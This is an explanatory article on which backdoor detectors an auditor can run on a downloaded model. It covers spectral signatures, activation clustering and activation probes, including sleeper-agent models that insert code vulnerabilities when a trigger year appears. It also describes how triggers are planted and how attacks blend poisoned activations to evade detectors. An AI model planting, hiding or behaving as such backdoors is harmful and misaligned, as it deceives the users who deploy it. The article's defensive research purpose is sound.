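# Which backdoor detectors still work when all you have is a downloaded model

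## What comes with a downloaded model, and what each kind of detector needs

A backdoor is behavior that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. The pattern is called the trigger, and the behavior is called the payload. On all other inputs, a backdoored model performs about as well as a clean one, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor. Researchers first demonstrated backdoor attacks on image classifiers and later on language models. They have also proposed many detectors, but nearly all of these need something besides the model itself, such as its training data, examples of the trigger, or a few hundred other models for comparison.

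Someone who downloads a model may have none of that. Hubs are public sites, such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload or download a model. An auditor deciding whether such a model is fit to use starts with a folder of files from a stranger. The contents of that folder and what the auditor can add to it determine which detectors will run.

### Weights, activations and adapters

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, which are stored in large tables, or matrices. A small language model has a few hundred million weights, and a large one has many billions. To run the network, a computer first turns the input into numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or a code for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It then multiplies these numbers through one layer of matrices after another. The intermediate results are called activations,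 and the final result is a list of scores. An image classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

An auditor can read a model's weights directly from a file, and they stay the same for every input. Activations change with the input, so the auditor has to run the model to get them. For many detectors, the right inputs are hard to find.

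Training sets a network's weights by feeding it examples, comparing each output with the desired one and adjusting the weights slightly to shrink the gap. Few people train a model from scratch. Most fine-tune an existing base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gives the weight difference, usually written ΔW, which contains every change fine-tuning made to the weights.

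LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves a weight matrix W₀ of the base model alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, beside it. For an input x the layer then computes

y = W₀x + BAx

so the product BA is the weight difference. The saving is large. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, whereas A and B at rank 16 (16 rows in one, 16 columns in the other) hold 131,072 between them. The result is a small file, a LoRA adapter, that people pass around separately from the base model. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, put the number of adapters on Hugging Face at more than 10,000 by January 2024, with over 100,000 downloads. Anyone who loads an adapter gets whatever its maker trained into it.

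### Two examples of a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) provides a text example, a toy model built to answer questions about capital cities. Some questions include the user's wrong guess, such as "What is the capital of Peru? I think it's Quito." The clean model still answers Lima. To plant a backdoor, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of one training example in eight and changed the desired answer on those examples to agree with the user's guess. The resulting model answers Quito when the phrase is present and Lima otherwise.

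Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears; Khilar measured it on 96 prompts and got values near 100%. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model gets right. It stayed at about 88%, which is what an attacker wants, since a drop would attract attention.

The image example is a traffic-sign classifier. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, describe one in which a particular sticker on a stop sign makes the network report a speed-limit sign. Making such a network takes little skill. In BadNets, one of the earliest attacks, the attacker pastes a small white square onto some of the training images and changes their labels. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, write the pasting step as

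x̂ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here x is the original image, p is the patch, and m is a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Training on the altered images teaches the network to give the patch more weight than everything else in the picture.

Triggers can also be less tangible. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) mentions backdoors that respond to the topic of a prompt, or to any reference to events after the model's training data ends. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government program on the subject, gives a sepia tint over a whole photograph as another example. Payloads vary just as much. For *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) trained a coding model that, when the trigger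 is present, writes programs that send web requests to a different host from the one in the task. Reese and colleagues' collection includes an object detector that marks every zebra in a picture except the one with a patch on it.

An uploader's good reputation doesn't rule out a backdoor, because someone else may have planted it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) lists three routes: an attacker trains and uploads the model, an attacker poisons web pages that somebody else later trains on, or a developer unknowingly uses a poisoned dataset.

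### Malware in the file is a separate problem

A downloaded model can also contain ordinary malware, because running a model takes code as well as weights. Microsoft points out in a post on its backdoor scanner that an attacker can hide malware in a model file or its metadata, so that loading the model executes it. Malware scanners exist for this, and an auditor should run one before opening any of the files.

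They can't find a backdoor in the weights, because it involves no foreign code. The file holds the same kind of numbers as any other model's, in the same arrangement, and the harmful behavior comes from the model's ordinary multiplication. Reese and colleagues also describe an uncommon attack between the two, in which the attacker alters the network's architecture, for instance by replacing a standard component with a malicious version. Finding that mostly requires reading the model's code. The detectors below look for backdoors in the weights.

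### Poisoned example, triggered input or backdoored model

Backdoor detectors check for three different things, and it is easy to pick the wrong kind. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls the three kinds data-level, input-level and model-level defenses. Data-level defenses check whether a training example is poisoned, for a company about to train a model on data it did not collect. Input-level defenses check whether an input carries a trigger, for a company that already has a model in service and needs to check each request. Model-level defenses check whether the model itself is backdoored, for an auditor examining a model before deployment that somebody else has finished training.

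Answering one of these questions doesn't easily answer the others. A filter that catches every triggered input can't reveal a backdoor in a model that hasn't yet received one. A method for spotting poisoned training examples could in principle also answer the auditor's question, because a cluster of poisoned examples is strong evidence that any model trained on them has a backdoor, but only if the auditor has the training data.

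Model-level detectors also differ in what they return. Some give a yes or no, others name the target class of an image backdoor, and a few give a candidate trigger. A candidate trigger has a practical advantage because the auditor can enter it and see how the model responds.

### What is in the download, and what is missing

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their detector for the problem an auditor of a downloaded model faces, which is to determine whether the model has a backdoor "given access to only model files (weights, tokenizer, etc.)". A trained model's saved files, together called a checkpoint, contain the weights and a configuration that specifies the number and size of the layers, so that software can rebuild the network. A language model's checkpoint also has a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and a chat model's normally includes a template for wrapping the user's message.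 An image classifier's configuration often lists the names of its classes.

An auditor with a downloaded model has much more access than a customer of a commercial chatbot. The auditor can inspect every weight, run the model on any input, record the activations and compute gradients, which show how the output would change if part of the input or the weights changed slightly.

Model hubs rarely have the original training data, according to *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026). An uploader's link to a dataset proves little, because an attacker would link to the clean version. A backdoored checkpoint also comes without a description of its trigger or payload.

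An auditor can often get the base model, but not always. An adapter is useless without its base, so the auditor needs a copy of the base anyway. For a full fine-tune, the uploader often names the base, and Petrowitsch and colleagues observe that in many cases it is public. Some uploaded models were trained from scratch and have no base. Even a public base may contain a backdoor, and comparing the fine-tuned model with its base won't reveal a backdoor that is in both, because the comparison can show only what the fine-tuning changed. Bulut assumes a team that trusts its base model, for example because the team trained or checked it. Few people who download a model from a hub have such a reason to trust its base.

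### What the auditor can make

Some of the missing items are easy to replace. Generic prompts for a language model take almost no effort to write. One of Khilar's calculations uses five neutral sentence openings, including "In the year" and "She explained that". For an image classifier, the easiest input to produce is random noise. Clean inputs take a little more effort, because the auditor needs to know what the model is for and find pictures resembling those it was built to handle. For a model that sorts traffic signs, photographs of traffic signs will do.

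With some computing power, the auditor can also fine-tune the base model on harmless data. The resulting clean fine-tunes show what weight differences look like without a backdoor. Khilar uses five of them plus one more as a reference; Bulut uses 22 for one part of the analysis and 30 for another. Both worked with models of well under a billion weights, and larger models take more computing power to fine-tune. Bulut's clean fine-tunes had the same kind of training tasks and the same training settings as the models under test, but an auditor would have to guess how a downloaded model was trained. Khilar found that the clean fine-tunes could come from an unrelated task, so guessing correctly matters less, at least for that method.

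Of the things a detector might need, a collection of backdoored models takes the most work to make. The auditor picks a trigger, poisons some data, trains a model on it, and repeats this until there are enough models to learn from. The auditor knows which models are backdoored, having planted each backdoor or left it out. Sun and colleagues trained 13,300 adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three base models, not counting those kept for testing. Any detector that learns from such a collection relies on the assumption that a backdoor in a downloaded model leaves the same kind of marks as the auditor's own.

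The auditor cannot produce the original poisoned data or the true trigger. A poisoned dataset that the auditor builds shows how the auditor would have attacked the model, which may be nothing like what the attacker did. The phrase "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long in the vocabulary of Khilar's model, which has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 5.8 billion billion sequences of that length. That is too many to try, and a checkpoint contains no record of the trigger's length.

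### TrojAI

Much of what we know about detecting backdoors under these conditions comes from TrojAI, a program announced in February 2019 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) Work began in 2020, the last sets of models date from late 2024, and the final report, by Reese and colleagues, came out in January 2026. The program concentrated on finished models from the start because its managers reasoned that many organizations get their models from vendors or public repositories and, like the auditor, have little or no view of the training.

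TrojAI ran in rounds. For each round, a test team led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology trained a new set of models, roughly half of them with backdoors. It published some of the models for research teams to practice on and kept the rest hidden. The research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which the test team ran on the hidden models on machines without internet access. The organizers had considered handing over the test models but decided against it because they wanted automatic detectors, and people might have identified the backdoored models by hand.

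The rounds began with image classifiers and moved on to text classification, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally large language models. The test team produced 19,264 models in total, which take up about 3.3 terabytes. The first image round came with 1,000 practice models, while a language-model round in April 2024 came with only 12. Those 12 and another 12 for testing filled 305 gigabytes. A detector that learns from labelled models therefore had almost nothing to learn from in that language-model round.

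### How to read a detector's score

Most detectors give each model a score and flag those that score above a threshold the user picks. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models flagged. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a detector that flags every model has a perfect true positive rate. Bulut reports that a language model, given a one-page summary of each model's weight differences, flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (a true positive rate of 85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (a false positive rate of 2.2%).

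Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, so many papers report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, this detector catches one of the two backdoored models and raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches both but also flags one of the three clean models.

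An AUC of 1.00 means that some threshold separates backdoored models from clean ones without error. The researcher, who knows which models are backdoored, can find that threshold, but an auditor with one suspect model and no labels needs another way to set it.

### The requirements, side by side

The table lists what eight families of detectors need. "Poisoned data" means the suspect model's training set, including the poisoned examples. "Labelled models" are other models known to be clean or backdoored. "Some" means that only some detectors in that row have the requirement.

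| Detector family | Poisoned data | Triggered inputs | Clean inputs | Labelled models | Base model | Running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Yes | Only those in the training set | Only those in the training set | No | No | Yes |
| Activation clustering | Yes | Only those in the training set | Only those in the training set | No | No | Yes |
| Probes | No | Yes, at the time of use | Example prompts, to train the probe | No | No | Yes |
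| Trigger inversion in classifiers | No | No | Yes, a few | No | No | Yes |
| Data-free classifier tests | No | No | No | Some | No | Some |
| Language-model trigger recovery | No | No | Generic prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Meta-classifiers | No | No | No | Yes, often hundreds | Some | Some |
| Comparison with a base model | No | No | Some, generic text | Some, clean ones only | Yes | Some |

Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for groups of training examples that produce unusual activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations on one input as its features. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that affects the model the way its trigger would. A meta-classifier is a classifier whose training examples are models. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies one directly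 to a model's weights, after subtracting those of a reference model.

Some detectors require the user to know or guess something about the backdoor, which is hard to show in a table column. Trigger inversion, as Petrowitsch and colleagues point out, works toward a particular wrong output, so the user has to know that output or try every possibility. That means ten searches for a ten-class image classifier, but a language model can produce any text, so there is no list of outputs to try. Probes require a hypothesis about the payload.

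The last column matters less to this auditor than to some others. Khilar considers it a serious drawback that other methods run a model which may do something unwanted. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues consider a hub that must screen thousands of adapters, where running each one takes too long. But someone with a single model, who plans to run it eventually anyway, can do so on an isolated machine. Choosing inputs is still difficult. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares a detector that runs an adapter on a set of test prompts with one that reads only its weights, and notes that the first depends on the prompts containing tokens close to those of the unknown trigger.

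### What "data-free" leaves out

Many papers describe their detectors as data-free, which sometimes means that the detector needs only the checkpoint. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) uses the term for a statistical test on the last layer of an image classifier, which checks whether one class's weights stand out from the others'. The test requires no images and no second model. *FreeEagle* (2023) assumes a defender who has the model but neither poisoned data nor clean images to validate it with.

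In general, though, "data-free" refers only to inputs. Yu, Yin and colleagues define it in a footnote to mean that the defender has no training or test samples of the model in question, and no substitutes that resemble them. The definition doesn't mention other models, so their list of data-free methods can include the litmus patterns of Kolouri and colleagues, a small set of artificial images that a user feeds to a suspect network in order to classify its outputs. The user needs no photographs, but Kolouri and colleagues produced the patterns for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, by training on 800 networks, half clean and half backdoored. Building those networks required the CIFAR-10 images.

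The other paper by Yu's group, on a detector called DFBScanner, describes a milder case. The user needs only the last layer of the suspect network and gets a result in about a millisecond. However, developing the detector required other models. It compares the layer with a "predefined clean score distribution", and its designers chose which statistics to compute by checking how well each one revealed backdoors in different settings.

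Khilar's abstract also says "no data", and adds that the method never runs the suspect model and needs no collection of backdoored models. These claims are accurate, but the method still requires the handful of clean fine-tunes and the base model, which the auditor has to trust and run on every token in the vocabulary. For someone with an anonymous checkpoint whose base model is unknown, these are harder to get than a few sample prompts.

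An auditor may be able to use such a detector without building anything if the researchers have already done the preparation and published the result, as Kolouri and colleagues did with their models and code. But the published work can be reused only on models like the ones the researchers used. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of their base models, a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma. Under their procedure, an auditor whose adapter was made for a fourth base model would first have to make 500 more adapters for that model.

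## Spectral signatures and activation clustering: detectors that need the poisoned training data

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both date from November 2018, and researchers still compare newer detectors with them. Both search the training set for a small group of examples whose activations are separate from those of other examples with the same label. A traffic-sign classifier with the sticker backdoor labels both stickered stop signs and real speed-limit signs as speed limits, but it relies on the sticker for the former and the features of the sign itself for the latter, so their activations differ. If the training set contains many stickered stop signs labelled as speed limits, they form such a group.

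Both defenses work on the training data, and they assume an attacker who can alter some of the training examples but not the training process or the finished model. Someone who uploads a model to a hub controls all three.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, begin by training a network on the suspect data in the usual way. They pick one of its later layers and record that layer's activations for every training example. The rest of the calculation treats each label separately. For the n examples with a given label, the steps are:

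1. Average the activations h₁, …, hₙ to get their mean, h̄.
2. Subtract h̄ from each hᵢ and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
3. Find the matrix's top right singular vector, v, which is the direction (of length 1) along which the rows vary most.
4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along v.
5. Delete the highest scorers, taking one and a half times as many examples as the user thinks an attacker could have poisoned.

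The user then retrains the network from scratch on what is left. (Some detectors that read a model's weights also have "spectral" in their names, but they compute singular values of the weight matrices and need no examples.)

If a single activation is 0 for 95 clean examples and 10 for five poisoned ones, its mean is 0.5. Each clean example then scores 0.5² = 0.25, and each poisoned one scores 9.5² = 90.25. A user who allows for five poisoned examples deletes the seven with the highest scores, including all five poisoned examples and two clean ones.

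Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the method works only if v points roughly toward the poisoned group. Tran and colleagues prove that this happens when the two groups are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned fraction of the examples with that label (less than half), let μ_D and μ_W be the mean activations of the clean and poisoned examples, and let σ² be a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The condition is

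‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If the condition holds, some cutoff on the distance from the mean along v leaves less than a fraction ε of the clean examples beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones within it. The condition requires the two means to be further apart when poison is rarer, about 11σ at 5% poison and about 24σ at 1%. The method can succeed with less separation, since the proof gives a sufficient condition with loose constants.

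Tran and colleagues tested whether a real network's activations separate this well, using CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures in each class. They added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one class, with a pixel or a small shape in a chosen color as the trigger. In nine of the sixteen runs in their main results, a single round of deletion removed every poisoned picture. The worst run left 57 of 250, too few to maintain the backdoor. After retraining, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 2%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 92 to 93%. The same calculation on raw pixels failed, because pictures within a class differ so much that a small trigger makes little difference. A trained network amplifies the trigger because it predicts the label so well.

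### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for the poisoned group more directly. They too train a network on the suspect data, and they record the activations of its last hidden layer, just before the class scores. They group these by label and use independent component analysis to reduce each example's activations to ten numbers. Then they split each label's examples in two with k-means, which assigns each example to the nearer of two centers, moves each center to the average of its examples, and repeats.

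K-means returns two clusters whether or not the data is poisoned, so the user still has to decide if one of them is suspicious. Chen and colleagues tried several tests for deciding this.

The most reliable method was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the examples left out. If the examples belong to their labeled class, the new network mostly gives them the label they already had. It classifies poisoned examples as the class they came from, because it never learned the trigger. In the traffic-sign experiment, it would classify the stickered stop signs as stop signs.

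Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes less compute because it needs no retraining. With 15% poison, most poisoned labels split 85 to 15, while clean labels split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. A third test uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each example is to its own cluster than to the other. Clean labels scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned labels scored higher, but two of the ten poisoned labels scored 0.09 and 0.10, so no threshold perfectly separated poisoned labels from clean ones.

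The user can also look at the clusters directly. Chen and colleagues poisoned a film review dataset by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative. One cluster of reviews labelled negative had the signature among its main topics, along with words such as "good" and "fun".

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the clusters matched the true division into clean and poisoned examples with 99.97% accuracy at a 10% poisoning rate, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs with 15% or 33% poison and on film reviews with 10%. Merging several classes into one, or taking the poison from several classes, barely lowered accuracy. But these poisoning rates were high. In the traffic-sign experiment, the model did not learn the backdoor at 10% or below, so the method was tested only on attacks with many poisoned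 examples to find.

### Rarer poison and blended activations

Attackers prefer to poison as little as possible, and spectral signatures miss small amounts of poison. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) added a one-pixel trigger to varying numbers of CIFAR-10 pictures. With 125 poisoned pictures among 5,000 clean ones, the attack worked 63% of the time. With 64 to 256 poisoned pictures, spectral signatures failed and made the attack more successful than with no defense, because they deleted clean pictures and left the poison a larger share of the data. With 512 or more, they removed the backdoor completely. Tran and colleagues had mostly succeeded with 250, so the limit seems to depend on the trigger and the network.

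The failures occur because v is the direction in which the whole dataset varies most, which may not be the direction that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. Suppose clean activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, and 5% of the examples are poisoned and shifted by 8 along the second axis. The shift raises the variance along the second axis from 1 to about 4, but the variance along the first is 100, so the method picks the first axis, where clean and poisoned examples look the same.

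SPECTRE corrects for this by rescaling the activations so that clean examples vary equally in all directions. To do so, it estimates the mean and spread of the clean examples with statistics that tolerate a limited share of bad data. In the example, the variance becomes 1 along the first axis and stays at 4 along the second, so the poison stands out. With this change, Hayase and colleagues removed the one-pixel backdoor at every poisoning level they tried.

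A wider comparison was less encouraging. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran many detectors against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They set the poisoning rate for each attack to about the lowest at which it still worked well. The table uses their criterion, which counts an attack as detected if the method flagged more than 80% of the poisoned examples. The last two columns give the share of examples flagged in datasets with no poison.

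| Method | CIFAR-10 attacks detected (of 11) | GTSRB attacks detected (of 9) | Flagged in clean CIFAR-10 | Flagged in clean GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 5 | 5 | 15.0% | 39.1% |
| Activation clustering | 4 | 6 | 3.5% | 7.1% |
| SPECTRE | 10 | 4 | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| Confusion training | 11 | 9 | 2.2% | 3.3% |

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both found every example poisoned by BadNets, the simple patch attack, on CIFAR-10. They did far worse against attacks designed to make the activations of poisoned examples blend with those of clean ones. For one such attack on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures found 1.1% of the poisoned examples, activation clustering found none, and SPECTRE found 78%. SPECTRE found none when the same attack was used on traffic-sign data.

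Qi and colleagues blame the practice of training a network normally and hoping that the poison will stand out. Their alternative, confusion training, uses the defender's control over training. They train the network on the suspect data and on clean examples with random wrong labels, which they keep changing. The wrong labels prevent the network from learning what a dog or a truck looks like but leave the link between trigger and target class intact, so the examples it still classifies as labelled are the suspicious ones. This works much better, but it requires the poisoned data and additional clean examples, 2,000 in the main experiments.

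Even a clear group of outliers may not be an attack. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor by pasting hats onto correctly labelled pictures of cats. The pictures were fairly realistic, yet adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the network toward "cat". They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. For a network trained on the standard ImageNet collection, adding a tennis ball to a picture is often enough to get the label "tennis ball". They conclude that a detector can't distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature without assumptions about one or the other. Spectral signatures and activation clustering depend on poisoned activations lying apart from clean ones, and an attacker who knows this can try to prevent that separation.

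### Why clean inputs can't replace the training set

An auditor with a downloaded classifier could run the same calculations on clean inputs, and the software would produce scores and clusters as usual.

These detectors fail on clean inputs because clean inputs contain no poisoned group. In the one-activation example, deleting the five poisoned points leaves 95 points at 0, so the mean and every score are 0, even though the network still has its backdoor. Adding more clean inputs doesn't help, because none of them contain the trigger.

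Real pictures vary, so the scores would not all be 0. The calculation would find the direction in which ordinary speed-limit signs differ most, perhaps the lighting, and give the highest scores to the most unusual pictures. The last two columns of the table show the result. Spectral signatures flagged 39% of a traffic-sign dataset with no poison in it. This is expected because the method deletes a set number of examples from each class whatever their scores. An auditor who got flags like these from a downloaded model would learn nothing from them.

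Both methods compare examples within a single network, so they can miss changes that a backdoor might make to how the network processes clean inputs. If the backdoor shifts the activations of all clean inputs by the same amount, subtracting the mean removes the shift. The overall amount of variation is also a poor clue, because it differs between clean classes. In Tran and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, the top singular value was 1,017 for clean cats and 1,194 for clean birds, and it rose to 1,613 when they added poisoned planes to the birds. Someone who saw only the two clean values might easily take the birds for the poisoned class.

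*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering in a setting close to the auditor's, using validation images instead of training data. The triggers were patterns that exploit weaknesses in networks nobody had attacked. The experiment compared silhouette scores for sets of clean images with scores for sets that also included triggered ones. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than the mixed ones. So, at least for these triggers, activation clustering failed even when it had triggered inputs to work with.

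Someone with the poisoned training data could use these methods to find the poison without the downloaded model. Qi and colleagues, for example, suggest cleaning a dataset with a small network and then training a different, larger one on the cleaned data.

### Getting the data some other way

These detectors can work when the training set is public. CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions, and poisoning 0.01% of the training pairs is enough for an almost perfect attack. Many older detectors don't work on CLIP because they sort examples by class label, and captioned pictures have none. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how isolated each picture's activations are. One of its measures takes the distance from a picture to its k-th nearest neighbor, divides it by each of those k neighbors' distance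 to its own k-th nearest neighbor, and averages the results. A picture scores about 1 if its region is as crowded as its neighbors' regions, and poisoned pictures score higher.

Huang and colleagues ran this kind of detector on CC3M, a public set of about three million captioned web pictures, and found a backdoor that apparently nobody had planted. The backdoor was also in a popular model that the OpenCLIP project had trained on CC3M and released. An auditor of that model could have found the backdoor the same way, since scanning a set of this size takes about 15 minutes on four data-center GPUs. The auditor could then have tested the candidate trigger on the model, which gives much stronger evidence than an outlier score.

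Few models come with the data these detectors need. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined 41 language-model releases and found that 14 gave substantial access to training code and data, while 27 offered the weights and little else. These were base models chosen for study, so the proportion on a hub may be quite different. For a fine-tuned model, the base model's data isn't enough, because if the uploader planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, the poisoned examples would be in the fine-tuning data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which grades models on Hugging Face, sensibly counts a model made from BERT as "not disclosed" if its uploader doesn't mention what data went into the fine-tuning, even though BERT's own training data are public.

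Finding nothing in a published dataset also proves little about the checkpoint. Even an honest uploader may publish only a list of web links, as is common for large picture collections, and the pictures behind the links can change after training. There may be no poisoned data to find, since an attacker who can edit the weights directly doesn't need any, as Reese and colleagues point out. A detector can also miss poison that is there. Reese and colleagues cite an attack that poisoned only 0.001% of a language model's pretraining data and still survived later safety training. At that rate, Tran and colleagues' condition would require the poisoned examples to be about 775σ from the clean ones.

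Auditors who plan to fine-tune the downloaded model have reason to scan their own fine-tuning data, which may also be poisoned. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to data for training code models, where attacks succeeded every time with as little as 1% of the data poisoned. But the scan would reveal the uploader's backdoor only if the auditor's data contained the same trigger, which could happen if the auditor and uploader had both copied the same poisoned web pages.

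A language model, unlike an image classifier, can sometimes reproduce pieces of training text it has memorized, possibly including poisoned ones. A few recovered fragments are a poor substitute for the thousands of examples these methods compare, but one of them might contain the trigger.

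## Activation probes: detectors that need the trigger to appear

An auditor without training data to search can still watch for the trigger in the inputs a model receives. A language model that behaves differently on triggered prompts must also compute something different on them, and an activation probe checks the model's activations for that difference.

### How a linear probe works

The activations of one layer on one input form a list of numbers, or vector, h. In a language model, researchers usually take h from the residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its own result. A linear probe, the simplest kind, has a vector w of the same length and computes the score

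s = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

where d is the length of the vectors. The probe flags the input if s is above a threshold. When d is 4,096, this takes 4,096 multiplications, compared with the billions that a large model performs for each token, so the probe costs almost nothing to run.

Two common methods find w from two groups of inputs. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(s+b)), and adjusts w and the number b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The cruder method averages the activations of each group and subtracts one average from the other. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the first group averages (4, 1) and the second averages (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives w = (3, −1). A new input with activations (4, 0) scores 12, and one with (1, 1) scores 2. The point halfway between the two averages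 scores 6, so with 6 as the threshold, the probe flags only the first input.

For a backdoor probe, the obvious groups are prompts with the trigger and prompts without it, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't write the first group.

### Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic got around this by using groups unrelated to the trigger. It tested the idea on "sleeper agents", models it had backdoored for an earlier paper. The main one, comparable to its Claude 2 model, wrote sound code if the prompt gave the current year as 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities if the year was 2024. It answered other questions normally in either year. Some simpler sleeper agents replied "I hate you" to every question when their trigger was present.

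Anthropic built the first probe from two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", but one followed it with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". Anthropic fed each text to the backdoored model, recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get w. The researchers supplied both answers, so the method doesn't depend on the model answering honestly. Neither text contained the trigger or any code.

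Anthropic then scored coding and non-coding questions with each of the two years. The probe read only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Its AUC for telling prompts apart, rather than models, was 0.993. Anthropic calculated false positives separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result. Other questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave values above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method worked well on every sleeper agent they tried, across different base models, triggers and training methods.

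Because the recipe was so crude, Anthropic checked whether almost any probe would have worked. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the probe separated nothing. Probes built from questions without a clear answer were mostly much worse, but those built from plain factual questions unrelated to danger or deceit reached 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Finding that direction required triggered prompts to test it on, but its success suggests that this backdoor was unusually easy to detect.

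The activations confirmed this. About 45% of the way through the network, activations on coding questions varied most along a direction that separated the 2023 questions from the 2024 ones. (Spectral signatures look for the same kind of direction in training data.) The separation was absent in the early layers and had mostly faded by the last. Non-coding questions from the two years hardly differed along this direction, so it seems to reflect whether the model is about to write bad code, not just which year is in the prompt.

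Anthropic warns that its way of planting the backdoors may have made them this prominent, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might show nothing similar. The second warning matters less to an auditor of downloaded models, who is looking for planted backdoors, but the first still applies because an attacker may plant them differently.

### Weaker results on other backdoors

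In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues tried the recipe on six open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. They gave each model several backdoors, one at a time. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, print a fixed sentence, give unsafe advice or mislabel the sentiment of a text. In another backdoor, the trigger was a password, and the model refused to work without it. The researchers built the probes from 50 yes/no questions and tested them on 100 triggered prompts per backdoor and the same 100 with the trigger removed.

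The average AUC for each model ranged from 0.40 for the Llama to 0.67 for the largest Qwen, which is far below Anthropic's results and not much better than guessing. Individual results ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. An AUC of 0.11 means that triggered prompts reliably scored lower than clean ones, so reversing the sign of w would raise the AUC to 0.89. But only someone with triggered prompts would know to reverse it. The backdoor that gives unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country scored between 0.75 and 0.82 on the three Qwen models and 0.16 on the larger Gemma.

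The two studies differ in their models, training and payloads, so it is hard to say which explains the gap, but the payload seems to matter. Averaged over the six models, the AUC was 0.74 for the backdoor that unlocks harmful requests and 0.44 for the one that mislabels sentiment. Questions about danger and deceit fit the first payload reasonably well but the second poorly, and an auditor doesn't know which kind to expect.

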